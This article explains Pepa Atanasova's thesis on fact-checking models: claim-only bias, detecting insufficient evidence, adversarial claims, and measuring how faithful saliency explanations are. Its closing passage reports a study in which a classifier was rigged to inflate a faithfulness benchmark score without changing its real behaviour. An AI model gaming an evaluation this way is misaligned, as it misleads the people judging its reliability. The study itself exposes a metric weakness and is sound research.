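# Pepa Atanasova's PhD thesis "Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text"

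## What the thesis asks, how it is built and what recognition it received

*Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* is Pepa Atanasova's doctoral dissertation, submitted to the University of Copenhagen on 16 September 2022. It is in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Most of it concerns automated fact-checking, in which software reads a statement and some source material and decides whether the material supports the statement. The software is usually a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights, and people can't tell why it made a decision just by looking at those weights. Atanasova asks how to find out whether such a model reaches its answers soundly, and how to obtain trustworthy explanations of those answers.

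Isabelle Augenstein, Jakob Grue Simonsen and Christina Lioma supervised the work, and the European Union funded it through a Marie Skłodowska-Curie grant under its Horizon 2020 programme. The dissertation gathers seven co-authored papers from 2020 to 2022 into three parts, preceded by a summary. Augenstein co-authored all seven. Instead of fact-checking, some experiments address related tasks such as question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

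### A right verdict for the wrong reason

A fact-checking model checks a claim against a text, called the evidence, and returns a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For the claim "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" and the evidence "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons", the correct verdict is "refuted".

This claim comes from FEVER, the dataset that much of the field uses to train and test its models. To build it, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) gave annotators sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. The annotators wrote short claims from these sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating them, swapping one person or place for another, or making them more general. Annotators who did not know the source sentence then gave each of the 185,445 claims one of the three verdicts and, for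 supported and refuted claims, marked the sentences that justified the verdict. The annotators were told not to use their own knowledge of the world. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because she might hold both citizenships, so the right label is "not enough information".

A model can do well on FEVER without reading the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a widely used language model from Google, on the claims alone. It gave the right verdict 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. This was largely because people tend to write false claims by using negation. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in claims were in those labelled "refuted". Thorne and colleagues had noticed the problem in their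 trials, when most annotators struggled to negate a claim in any way other than adding "not". They redesigned the annotation screen to discourage this, but evidently the change was not enough to prevent it.

So a model that merely reacts to "did not" gets the Magic Johnson claim right. If the evidence were changed to "He played for the Giants and no other team", the claim would be supported, but the model would still answer "refuted". Schuster and colleagues built a test on this principle. For each of 239 original pairs, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that contradicted the first. They then paired each claim with both pieces of evidence, so that every claim appears once as supported and once as refuted, and its wording alone doesn't reveal the verdict. The leading system from the FEVER competition had scored 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims, but it scored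 58.7% on the new test, where random guessing would score 50%. Predicting the verdict from the claim's wording is known as claim-only bias, and Atanasova addresses it in more than one of her papers.

Plain accuracy can mislead in a duller way too, when some verdicts are much more common than others. FEVER's training set has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted ones and 35,639 without enough information. A program that answered "supported" every time would be right in 55% of cases and would have learned nothing. For this reason the thesis reports most of its verdict results as macro F1. For each label one first computes the precision (of the times the model used the label, how often it was right) and the recall (of the cases that truly carry the label, how many the model found), and combines them:

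F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the labels, with each label counting equally. The program that always answers "supported" has a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of 0.71. It scores 0 on the other two labels, so its macro F1 is about 0.24, a fairer description of the program than its 55% accuracy. Some of the papers multiply the score by 100. Macro F1 doesn't reveal claim-only bias, since a model can find all three labels from the wording of the claims. Detecting that bias requires specially built inputs.

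### Accountability, transparency and the argument that joins them

Atanasova uses "accountability" to mean testing a model on such purpose-built inputs to find and correct flaws in how it reaches its outputs. This is narrower and more technical than the word's usual sense in law and politics, which concerns who must answer for a decision. The inputs may probe for a particular skill or weakness, as the crossed Magic Johnson pairs do. They may also be adversarial, meaning that someone has written or altered them to push the model into a wrong answer.

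In the thesis, transparency means explaining why a model made a particular prediction. Atanasova uses the term more or less interchangeably with "explainability". The explanations in her papers take two main forms. A saliency explanation scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to the prediction, like a text with the important words highlighted. A written explanation consists of sentences that a system either copies from the input or writes itself.

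The first two parts of the thesis, on accountability and transparency, are connected by the argument that an explanation of a model is the output of another method, which can also fail. Atanasova shows one tweet for which several well-known saliency techniques, applied to the same prediction by the same model, highlight different words and sometimes contradict one another, so they cannot all be right about what the model used. People rely on explanations to decide whether to trust a prediction, and developers rely on them to find faults, so a bad explanation can hide a flaw it should reveal.

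The third part of the thesis tests the explanations themselves, because a misleading explanation can be worse than none. Suppose that the model that reacts only to "did not" came with an explanation highlighting "played point guard for the Lakers". A reader would find this convincing and wrongly conclude that the model had used the evidence. In the slides for an award ceremony, Atanasova (2023) arranged the whole project as questions around a claim that borax cures joint pain and other ailments. Two of the questions are whether the model's reasoning is flawed and whether one can trust the explanations.

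The argument is sound, but it is easier to apply to some explanations than to others. Saliency scores refer directly to words in the input, so one can remove the high-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes. An explanation written in new sentences doesn't directly identify input words to remove, so it is harder to test this way. Atanasova acknowledges in her summary that systems that learn to write explanations by imitating human ones are not guaranteed to convey the model's own reasons, and she leaves testing such explanations to future work.

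### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

The diagnostic part of the thesis measures several qualities of explanations, which Atanasova calls diagnostic properties. They include faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and human agreement, the degree to which it matches the explanation that people would give. Atanasova notes that agreement with people does not show that an explanation's scores explain the model's prediction, but she measures it because people probably find explanations like their own easier to follow.

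A worked example in *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows the difference between human agreement and faithfulness. A model rates the film-review phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, with a score of 0.78. One saliency technique picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Most people would pick much the same words, so human agreement is high. The faithfulness test uses only the model, which scores 0.72 when given just those two words and 0.50 when given none. The two words therefore preserve 0.22 of the original 0.28 above the empty input, or 79%. To compare this with how other words would do, the test repeats the procedure with 50 random selections of the same size. The two adjectives beat 46 of them, which is good evidence that the model relied on those adjectives.

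A different technique might highlight "a". People would reject that explanation at once, but it could still be faithful, because a badly trained model might really rely on "a". In four such cases that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the highlighted "a" beat none of the random selections, so the explanation failed on both faithfulness and human agreement. Across a larger set of sentence pairs, they detected no correlation between the two in any of three language models. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation, but a correlation strong enough for either quality to stand in for the other looks very unlikely on that task.

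In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions as a result, although every explanation was false. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

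They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation and the model differ. They ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no, and Atanasova follows them by measuring each of her diagnostic properties numerically.

### The seven papers

| Part of the thesis | Paper | What it contributes |
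|---|---|---|
| Accountability | *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) | Removes pieces of the evidence to see whether models notice the gap |
| Accountability | *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (2020) | Writes readable claims that mislead a fact-checking model |
| Explainability | *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) | Trains one model to give a verdict and select sentences that justify it |
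| Explainability | *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2022) | Edits the selected sentences into smoother text |
| Explainability | *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2021) | Collects real political claims whose verdicts need several linked pieces of evidence |
| Explainability diagnostics | *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) | Compares saliency techniques on faithfulness, human agreement and other properties |
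| Explainability diagnostics | *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2022) | Uses some of those properties as training goals for a model that explains itself |

The thesis arranges its papers by argument rather than date. Three of them appeared in 2020, one in each part, so work on testing explanations began alongside work on producing them. The parts also overlap. Atanasova places the paper on political claims under explainability but counts its dataset as a contribution to accountability too. Shailza Jolly is the first author of the post-editing paper, and Wojciech Ostrowski is the first author of the one on political claims. Atanasova is first or joint first author of the other five.

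### Two awards and a book

Atanasova's thesis won two European prizes in 2023. Her university mentioned both in *New Faculty Member in DIKU's NLP Section* (2024), which announced her promotion to tenure-track assistant professor.

The first prize was the inaugural Best Dissertation Award of Informatics Europe, an association of nearly 200 university departments and research institutes. According to Informatics Europe (2023), the ceremony took place in Edinburgh on 24 October 2023, and the winner received 3,000 euros from Springer Nature and an invitation to publish the thesis with Springer. Each of the 19 participating institutions selected and nominated one dissertation. Two committee members reviewed each dissertation, and the seven that both reviewers considered excellent went on to a second round, in which every member ranked all seven. The committee then met and chose one winner and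 four runners-up, who were from ETH Zurich, TU Wien, Eindhoven University of Technology and the Politecnico di Milano.

Springer published a revised, 199-page version under the same title, Atanasova (2024). The book's blurb overstates the award by saying it went to "the most outstanding European PhD thesis in the field of computer science". Only members of Informatics Europe could nominate, each could put forward one thesis, and roughly one member in ten did so. The committee chose the best of 19 dissertations, each of which had already come first at its own institution. That is a real distinction, but most European computer science theses from those years were never considered. Springer also sponsored the prize.

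The second prize came from ELLIS, a European network for machine learning research. Its entry rules were wider, and any European dissertation in artificial intelligence, machine learning or a related field could be nominated. ELLIS (2023) announced on 7 December 2023 that Atanasova shared the award with Robert Geirhos of the University of Tübingen, who had compared how people and machines recognise objects. Each received 2,500 euros. The judges considered technical depth, the significance of the research and its potential impact on theory and practice. ELLIS commended Atanasova's thesis for its automatic generation of test datasets and its diagnostics for explanations. Among the results on explainability, it gave most prominence to a new task, generating free-text explanations for fact-checking verdicts, and to the first method for doing it.

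## Do fact-checking models notice when evidence is missing?

A model that relies on its evidence should change its answer to "not enough information" when someone removes the part that settles the claim. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether three models do this, a task they call evidence sufficiency prediction. The task matters because rumours often spread before any reliable source has covered them, and a model that gives a verdict without evidence is guessing.

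### Cutting pieces out of the evidence

Like FEVER, the study's two other datasets, HoVer and VitaminC, are built from English Wikipedia. Checking a HoVer claim requires combining two to four sentences from different articles. HoVer has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", and the second covers both refuted claims and claims without enough evidence. VitaminC is based on edits that changed a fact in an article. Its annotators wrote claims that one version of a sentence supports and the other refutes, so a model has to read the evidence to label the claim correctly.

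Atanasova and colleagues first trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on each dataset. RoBERTa is BERT with better training settings, and ALBERT is a smaller model also trained to judge whether sentences belong together. The researchers kept only test claims that all three models got right with the full evidence, so any later change in a model's answer had to come from removing evidence.

A program then shortened the evidence. In FEVER and HoVer, it could remove a whole sentence. In all three datasets, it could remove a part that the sentence doesn't need to be grammatical, such as a prepositional phrase, subordinate clause, adjective, adverb, number or part of a date. The researchers deleted words rather than replacing them because a new word might influence the model.

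For example, one FEVER claim is that the film *Colombiana* was released on 1 October 2001, but the evidence gives the date as 1 October 2011, which refutes the claim. Without the year, the day and month fit the claim but don't confirm it, so the right answer becomes "not enough information". Removing other details doesn't always change the answer. If the claim is that Efraim Diveroli received a federal prison sentence, and the evidence is that he got four years, removing "four" leaves the claim supported.

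To find out which cuts mattered, the researchers asked people. They sorted the shortened examples into those where all three models kept their verdict, those where all three switched to "not enough information", and those where the models disagreed, and took 1,000 of each. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test then judged whether the remaining evidence was still sufficient, without using their own knowledge of the subject. The majority answer became the correct label. The researchers measured how well three annotators agreed with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

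kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the original labels in FEVER and 0.63 in HoVer, so their judgements are a solid standard for evaluating the models. The resulting 3,000 examples form a dataset called SufficientFacts.

### What the models missed

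When all three models switched to "not enough information", the annotators agreed with them in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three kept their verdict, the annotators found the evidence insufficient in 430 of 1,000. The models' verdicts were therefore much less trustworthy than their abstentions. These figures don't measure how often a model would err on randomly shortened evidence, because the researchers took equal numbers of cases from each group.

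| Dataset and type of cut | All models kept their verdict, but annotators found the evidence insufficient | All models switched to "not enough information", and annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, whole sentences | 119 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| HoVer, whole sentences | 156 of 200 | 195 of 200 |
| FEVER, phrases | 51 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| HoVer, phrases | 55 of 200 | 199 of 200 |
| VitaminC, phrases | 49 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

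Most of the mistakes that all the models made involve missing sentences. When the models kept their verdict after a whole sentence was removed from the evidence, they were wrong to do so in 275 of 400 cases (69%), compared with 155 of 600 (26%) when a phrase was removed. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble combining information from several sentences. The results for HoVer fit this explanation, since checking its claims requires combining information in this way.

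Among the types of phrase removed, the models were worst at noticing missing adverbs. They detected only 21% of the cases in which removing an adverb had left the evidence insufficient. Subordinate clauses were the next hardest. Dates were the easiest, at 63%, followed by numbers. One claim says that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows only that he revised it, which isn't enough to prove the claim.

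ALBERT was the best of the three at detecting insufficient evidence, and BERT was the worst. But on examples where the evidence was still sufficient, the order was reversed. ALBERT's advantage may therefore come partly from answering "not enough information" more readily, rather than from interpreting the text better.

Claim-only bias explains some of the failures. When the researchers gave the models HoVer claims with no evidence, BERT still classified 36% of them as having enough information, RoBERTa 23% and ALBERT 14%. For FEVER and VitaminC the figure was under 4%. That is surprising for FEVER, given how much Schuster and colleagues' model could learn from its claims alone. However, missing evidence is obvious when the evidence field is empty, so a model could handle that case correctly and still rely on the claim's wording when given some evidence.

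The models may also use facts they learned from the general text they were first trained on. Given no evidence, RoBERTa labelled the claim "The Times is a website" as refuted, which Atanasova and colleagues attribute to such knowledge.

A claim's wording can mislead a model even when the evidence is complete. In the thesis's other paper on accountability, Atanasova, Dustin Wright and Augenstein tested a RoBERTa model on automatically generated claims meant to cause errors while remaining readable and keeping their correct labels. The model's macro F1 fell from 0.866 on the original claims to 0.635 on the new ones. Some of its apparent errors are debatable, because two annotators often disagreed about the correct labels (their agreement was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and a third had to settle the disputed cases.

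### Training models to notice gaps

The same cutting program can produce training examples. For each claim with sufficient evidence, the researchers shortened the evidence in different ways and kept the versions that the two models not being trained both judged insufficient. When training BERT, for instance, they used RoBERTa and ALBERT. This avoids paying people to label the examples, and the 972 out of 1,000 result suggests that the labels are mostly right.

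They also took a distracting sentence from the same article, choosing the one that shared the most words with the claim. The verdict should stay the same when this sentence is added to the original evidence, and should be "not enough information" when it is the only evidence. A model that only counts shared words will get the second case wrong, so the example discourages relying on word overlap.

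The first remedy simply adds all these examples to the training data with their labels. The second changes the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = verdict loss + contrastive loss

The verdict loss is high when the model gives the wrong label. The contrastive loss concerns the model's internal representation of each example, a list of numbers that it computes before choosing a label. With the signs that its purpose requires, it is:

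contrastive loss = −log σ(s(e, e⁺)) − Σ log σ(1 − s(e, e⁻))

Here e represents the claim with its original evidence, e⁺ the version with the distracting sentence added, and each e⁻ a version with insufficient evidence. The function s measures how similar two representations are, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as e moves closer to e⁺ and further from every e⁻, so the model learns to distinguish harmless additions from cuts that leave the evidence insufficient. Atanasova prints the formula without the minus signs, which must be a slip, since minimising that version would pull e towards each e⁻.

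Both remedies helped every model on SufficientFacts. The largest improvement was BERT's on HoVer, where its macro F1 rose from 58.15 to 74.98 with added examples and to 74.91 with the contrastive loss. (The thesis's text gives maximum gains of 17.8 and 17.2 points, but the largest gain in its results table is 16.8.) Added examples usually worked better. On VitaminC, they raised BERT's macro F1 from 58.51 to 72.93, while the contrastive loss raised it only to 62.34.

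The gains were much smaller on the ordinary test sets. ALBERT on HoVer gained the most, from 76.88 to 79.44, and no other model gained more than 1.5 points. So the training mainly taught the models to recognise when evidence was missing, without making their usual verdicts worse.

Training also reduced the share of SufficientFacts claims that the models decided without any evidence to under 1% on all three datasets. A later paper in the thesis reduces claim-only bias by training on properties of explanations. In one example, BERT had accepted the claim that Atlantic Records first released Celine Dion's album *Unison*, based on a sentence that gave only the release date. After either remedy, it answered "not enough information".

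Other errors remained after training. One HoVer claim credits a theory in physics to Louis Harold Gray, William Lawrence Bragg and a man knighted in 1920. The remaining evidence shows only that William Henry Bragg was knighted in 1920, but RoBERTa classified the claim as supported before and after both kinds of training.

The size of the improvement on SufficientFacts should be treated with some caution, because the same program removed text from the evidence in both the training examples and the test. A model might learn to recognise that kind of cut without getting equally good at noticing other gaps. The researchers also tested the models by replacing each claim's evidence with text about another claim that shared many of its words. Even before the extra training, the models detected between 70% and 98% of these substitutions, so unrelated evidence was easier to recognise than evidence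 with a piece missing. The extra training usually improved detection here too, but ALBERT's result on VitaminC fell from 80.69% to 75.69%.

The experiments also have wider limits. In the main ones, the models received evidence that annotators had selected, whereas a working system has to search for evidence and may find the wrong pages. All the evidence came from English Wikipedia, and the three models date from 2018 to 2020.

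### Newer models and insufficient evidence

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) suggests that how training data represents missing evidence matters a great deal. Qiu, Han and Huang trained models on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and research abstracts, and varied only the examples labelled "not enough information". Some had a fixed marker in place of evidence, some had unrelated text, and some had text on the right subject that didn't settle the claim.

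Models trained with the fixed marker scored 1.000 on that label when the test also used the marker. On related but insufficient text, they scored 0.000 in all 15 training runs across three types of model. On 54 difficult examples checked by people, such a model recognised none as insufficient, while a model trained on a mixture of all the kinds of missing evidence recognised 91.5%. This supports the approach of Atanasova and colleagues, whose training examples mostly keep text relevant to the claim.

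Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a newer language model that can do the task from instructions alone. Without extra training, it recognised 96.3% of the difficult examples, partly because it overused the label, giving it to 45.3% of all test examples when it was correct for only 34.5%. After training with the fixed marker, it also learned a shortcut and recognised only 1.1% of the difficult examples.

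For real-world claims, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested four openly available language models on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset drawn from fact-checking organisations. They first gave the models each claim's own evidence mixed with passages about other claims. When they then left only the unrelated passages, the systems still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of those verdicts may be correct, since a model can recall a well-known claim from its training, but the supplied text did not justify them. Missing all the relevant evidence is also easier to notice than missing a date or adverb, so the test doesn't show that these models would notice such small omissions.

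Abstaining more often isn't always an improvement. When the proper evidence was included, a 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 of the 300 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156. The larger model abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. These models are small by late-2026 standards, and the leading commercial systems may behave differently.

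In a second study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the causes of such unnecessary abstentions. They ran a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor and AVeriTeC. One version of the system, which searched a small store of evidence once, labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when they should have been supported or refuted. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15, and on the other 18 it gave a verdict that the surrounding software then overruled. In one case the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim but entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Anyone looking only at that final label would wrongly conclude that the search had failed.

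Conflicting evidence is even harder to handle. The AVeriTeC dataset has a separate verdict for it, but Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the dataset's second public competition scored above 0.1 on either that verdict or "not enough evidence". Telling a model to abstain may not solve this. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites an experiment by Setiawan in which that instruction worked well for small models when evidence was missing, but not when the evidence was misleading.

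The wording of a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 percentage points less often on neutral evidence when an earlier reply had confidently stated an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often when a user insisted on an answer and asked for confirmation. This increase may partly reflect the request for confirmation, because a model may reply that it cannot confirm the claim, and the study counts that as abstaining.

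## Measuring and improving the faithfulness of explanations

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) compares six well-known saliency techniques from three families to find out which give the best explanations.

Gradient-based techniques calculate how much the model's output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. Plain saliency uses this rate of change directly, Input×Gradient multiplies it by the word's own numbers, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. A model represents each word by a hundred or more numbers, and these techniques produce a value for each number. The researchers tried combining a word's values into one score by averaging them and by taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

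Perturbation-based techniques change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion blanks out one word at a time. Shapley value sampling adds a word to many random selections of the other words and averages the resulting changes in the output.

Simplification methods replace the model with one that people can understand. LIME, the best-known of these, trains a linear model to approximate the original model's behaviour around a single input, then uses the linear model's weights as the scores.

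### Five diagnostic properties

Mean average precision measures human agreement. For each text, one ranks the words from highest to lowest score. At each word that people marked as important, one computes the share of words up to and including it that are marked, and then averages these shares. If people marked two words and these rank first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, which average to 0.83. Mean average precision is the mean of these averages over the test set.

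Masking measures faithfulness by replacing words with a blank marker, starting with the highest-scoring words. If the scores are faithful, the model's performance should fall quickly. Suppose a model is 95% confident that "a truly wonderful little film" is positive. Explanation A ranks the words "wonderful", "truly", "little", "film", "a", and explanation B ranks them in reverse, so masking starts with "wonderful" for A and with "a" for B.

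| Share of words masked | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, explanation A (invented) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Confidence, explanation B (invented) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

To find the area under each curve, one averages each pair of neighbouring values, adds up the averages and multiplies by the step size:

A: 20 × (0.75 + 0.525 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50) = 55.5

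B: 20 × (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.925 + 0.875 + 0.675) = 87.5

A has the smaller area, so it is the more faithful explanation. The study masks words in steps of 10% and measures performance on the whole test set instead of confidence on one sentence. Its printed formula gives the area under the *loss* of performance, where larger would be better. But in its results lower is better, so the reported figures must be areas under performance itself, as in the example.

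Confidence indication is the degree to which the scores reveal how sure the model was. For each input, the researchers took the differences between the scores for the predicted label and those for the other labels, and used them to predict the model's confidence:

confidence error = average of |actual confidence − predicted confidence|

The other two properties concern consistency. For rationale consistency, the researchers gave the same input to two copies of a model that had started training from different random weights. If the copies process the input similarly, their explanations should be similar too. For dataset consistency, they compared two inputs to the same model. Both measures use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together without exception and about 0 when they are unrelated:

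consistency = Spearman(difference in internal activity, difference in saliency scores)

This assumes that similar activity inside a network means similar reasoning, which is plausible but which the study doesn't test.

### How the techniques compared

The experiments used three datasets in which people had marked the important words: e-SNLI (pairs of sentences for natural language inference), film reviews and tweets. The film reviews average 835 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with fewer than 30 for the others. The researchers tested BERT and two older kinds of network, a CNN (which detects short patterns of words) and an LSTM (which reads a text in sequence). They trained five copies of each model on each dataset and used random scores as a baseline.

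These are some of the results for BERT on e-SNLI. The last column is the average of all five properties after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1.

| Technique | Human agreement (higher is better) | Faithfulness area (lower is better) | Confidence error (lower is better) | Rationale consistency (higher is better) | Dataset consistency (higher is better) | Overall (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
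| Random scores | 0.297 | 56.05 | 0.276 | −0.004 | 0.047 | 0.201 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.511 | 56.05 | 0.158 | 0.310 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 55.24 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.523 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.14 | 0.136 | 0.519 | 0.372 | 0.809 |
| Input×Gradient, L2 norm | 0.624 | 37.05 | 0.258 | 0.311 | 0.399 | 0.796 |
| Input×Gradient, average | 0.356 | 56.98 | 0.242 | −0.102 | 0.319 | 0.364 |

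(The faithfulness figures for Shapley value sampling and random scores are identical, as are their standard deviations, so one may be a copying error.)

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based techniques are the best for all three models and all three tasks. On the overall score, a gradient-based technique came first in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and second to LIME in the other two. Gradient-based techniques also needed much less computation. For BERT on e-SNLI, Shapley value sampling needed about 330 times as much.

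However, the result depends heavily on how one reduces the numbers for each word to a single score. Over the nine combinations, Input×Gradient has a mean overall score of 0.74 with the L2 norm but 0.48 with averaging, which is worse than LIME (0.60), Shapley value sampling (0.57) and occlusion (0.54). The researchers suggest that averaging smooths out differences between words. That can't be the whole explanation, because plain saliency does about equally well either way (0.73 and 0.71).

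The advantage of gradient-based techniques also varies by property. They had the best faithfulness in all nine combinations and the best human agreement in eight. But LIME or a perturbation-based technique had the best rationale consistency in four and the best dataset consistency in six, and they usually predicted the model's confidence better too. The paper names confidence indication as the only strong exception to its conclusion, but its detailed results are more mixed than that.

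The evidence is weakest for film reviews, where the most faithful technique for BERT had an area of 49.05 and random scores had 49.26. The standard deviation between the five copies was about 9, so this difference is no evidence that any technique identified the words BERT relied on. Random scores contain no information about the model, yet they also reached a rationale consistency of 0.426 with the CNN on these reviews. The measure must have reflected something else, perhaps the length of the reviews.

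The area under the curve is a fair way to compare techniques on one model, but not to compare models. A model that performs worse to begin with has less area under its curve, so its explanations can look more faithful. Atanasova and colleagues report that most techniques were more faithful for the CNN than for the other networks, but on e-SNLI the CNN started from a macro F1 of 0.768, compared with 0.892 for BERT.

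### Training a model to give better explanations

In a later paper, the same researchers used three of the properties as training goals. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, built a BERT model that reads a claim or question together with a document, gives each sentence an importance score from 0 to 1, and presents those scoring at least 0.5 as its explanation. The model combines these scores with its preliminary prediction to reach its answer, so the explanation has some influence on the answer. The basic version learns from correct answers and from sentences that people marked as explanations:

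total loss = answer loss + explanation loss

To train for faithfulness, the researchers had the model answer again from only the selected sentences, and once more from only the rest. They rewarded it as follows:

reward = (answers unchanged with selected sentences only) − (answers unchanged with unselected sentences only) − |share of sentences selected − λ|

The first term rewards explanations that are sufficient for the answer. The second penalises the model for leaving out sentences that would have been enough by themselves. The third keeps the length of the explanation near a chosen target, λ, since otherwise the model could select every sentence.

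For data consistency, they masked some random words and penalised any change in the sentence scores:

data consistency loss = |sentence scores − sentence scores after masking|

This is simpler than the dataset consistency of the earlier study, because it involves no comparison of internal activity. For confidence indication, a small additional layer predicts the model's confidence from the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the sentence scores:

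confidence loss = |actual confidence − predicted confidence|

The experiments used FEVER (without the claims labelled "not enough information"), film reviews, and MultiRC, in which the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct. The table gives the F1 score for how well the selected sentences matched those people marked.

| Training | FEVER | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
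| With human explanations | 93.9 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| and faithfulness | 93.3 | 78.6 | 74.9 |
| and data consistency | 94.4 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| and confidence indication | 93.8 | 78.1 | 74.3 |
| and all three | 94.3 | 79.6 | 74.4 |
| Without human explanations | 56.1 | 34.8 | 50.0 |
| and faithfulness | 51.6 | 24.4 | 64.6 |
| and data consistency | 46.9 | 38.1 | 63.8 |
| and confidence indication | 57.5 | 25.4 | 60.0 |
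| and all three | 57.3 | 37.4 | 63.6 |

When the model learned from human explanations, the extra goals added at most 1.3 points. The paper's text mentions explanation gains of up to 2.5 points, but its results table shows none that large. The basic model's design made a much bigger difference. On MultiRC, the basic model scored 78.3, compared with 51.4 for an earlier system that encoded each sentence separately.

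Without human explanations, the model selected sentences that were far from what people chose. The extra goals didn't fix this, helping on film reviews but often making the match worse on the other two datasets. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that a model needs human explanations to learn to give the right answers for the right reasons. Their results support this for the design they tested. They suspect that this design is poorly suited to learning without such explanations, because it reads all the sentences together and may come to treat them as equally important. Despite the poor match, the explanations may have been faithful, since the model may have relied on the sentences it selected.

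The extra training goals improved the properties they targeted. With faithfulness training, the model gave the same answer from the selected sentences alone for 97.4% of FEVER claims, up from 85.1%. The gains were smaller on film reviews (94.8% to 96.6%) and MultiRC (81.7% to 82.3%). Masking changed MultiRC sentence scores by 3.01 on average with data consistency training, down from 7.83 without it. Confidence training brought the explanation's confidence closer to the answer's on all three datasets.

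In one example, the claim is that Zoey Deutch did not play Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. The basic model correctly predicted "refuted", but the sentence it selected as its explanation states only that Deutch is an American actress. After faithfulness training, it selected the sentence that names the role.

Even then, the model's answer often didn't depend on its explanation. When the researchers removed the selected sentences, the model still gave the same answer for 83.6% of FEVER claims, down only slightly from 85.1% before faithfulness training. Some documents contain several sentences that would each settle the claim, but the model probably also judged some claims without using the evidence. Given FEVER claims without any evidence, the basic model reached a macro F1 of 75.6. Data consistency training lowered this to 68.2, which the researchers take as a sign of greater reliance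 on the evidence, but accuracy barely changed (75.7% to 75.6%).

### Does masking reveal what a model relied on?

Both papers measure faithfulness by removing text, which can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Performance might then fall because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because the model has lost the words it relied on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase et al., 2021) gives the example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a blank marker creates an input that was absent from the sentiment training, so the output may reflect what the model was like before that training.

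Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how badly this can distort a score. They added a detector for texts with missing words to a film-review classifier. On complete reviews, the system gave the same predictions and explanations as before. When the highlighted words were removed, its confidence in its original answer fell to almost zero. This raised one technique's score from 0.18 to 0.89. Even the score for random highlighting rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that the best technique scored without the detector. No honest developer would build such a system, but a score that can be raised this way can't directly measure what the model relied on.

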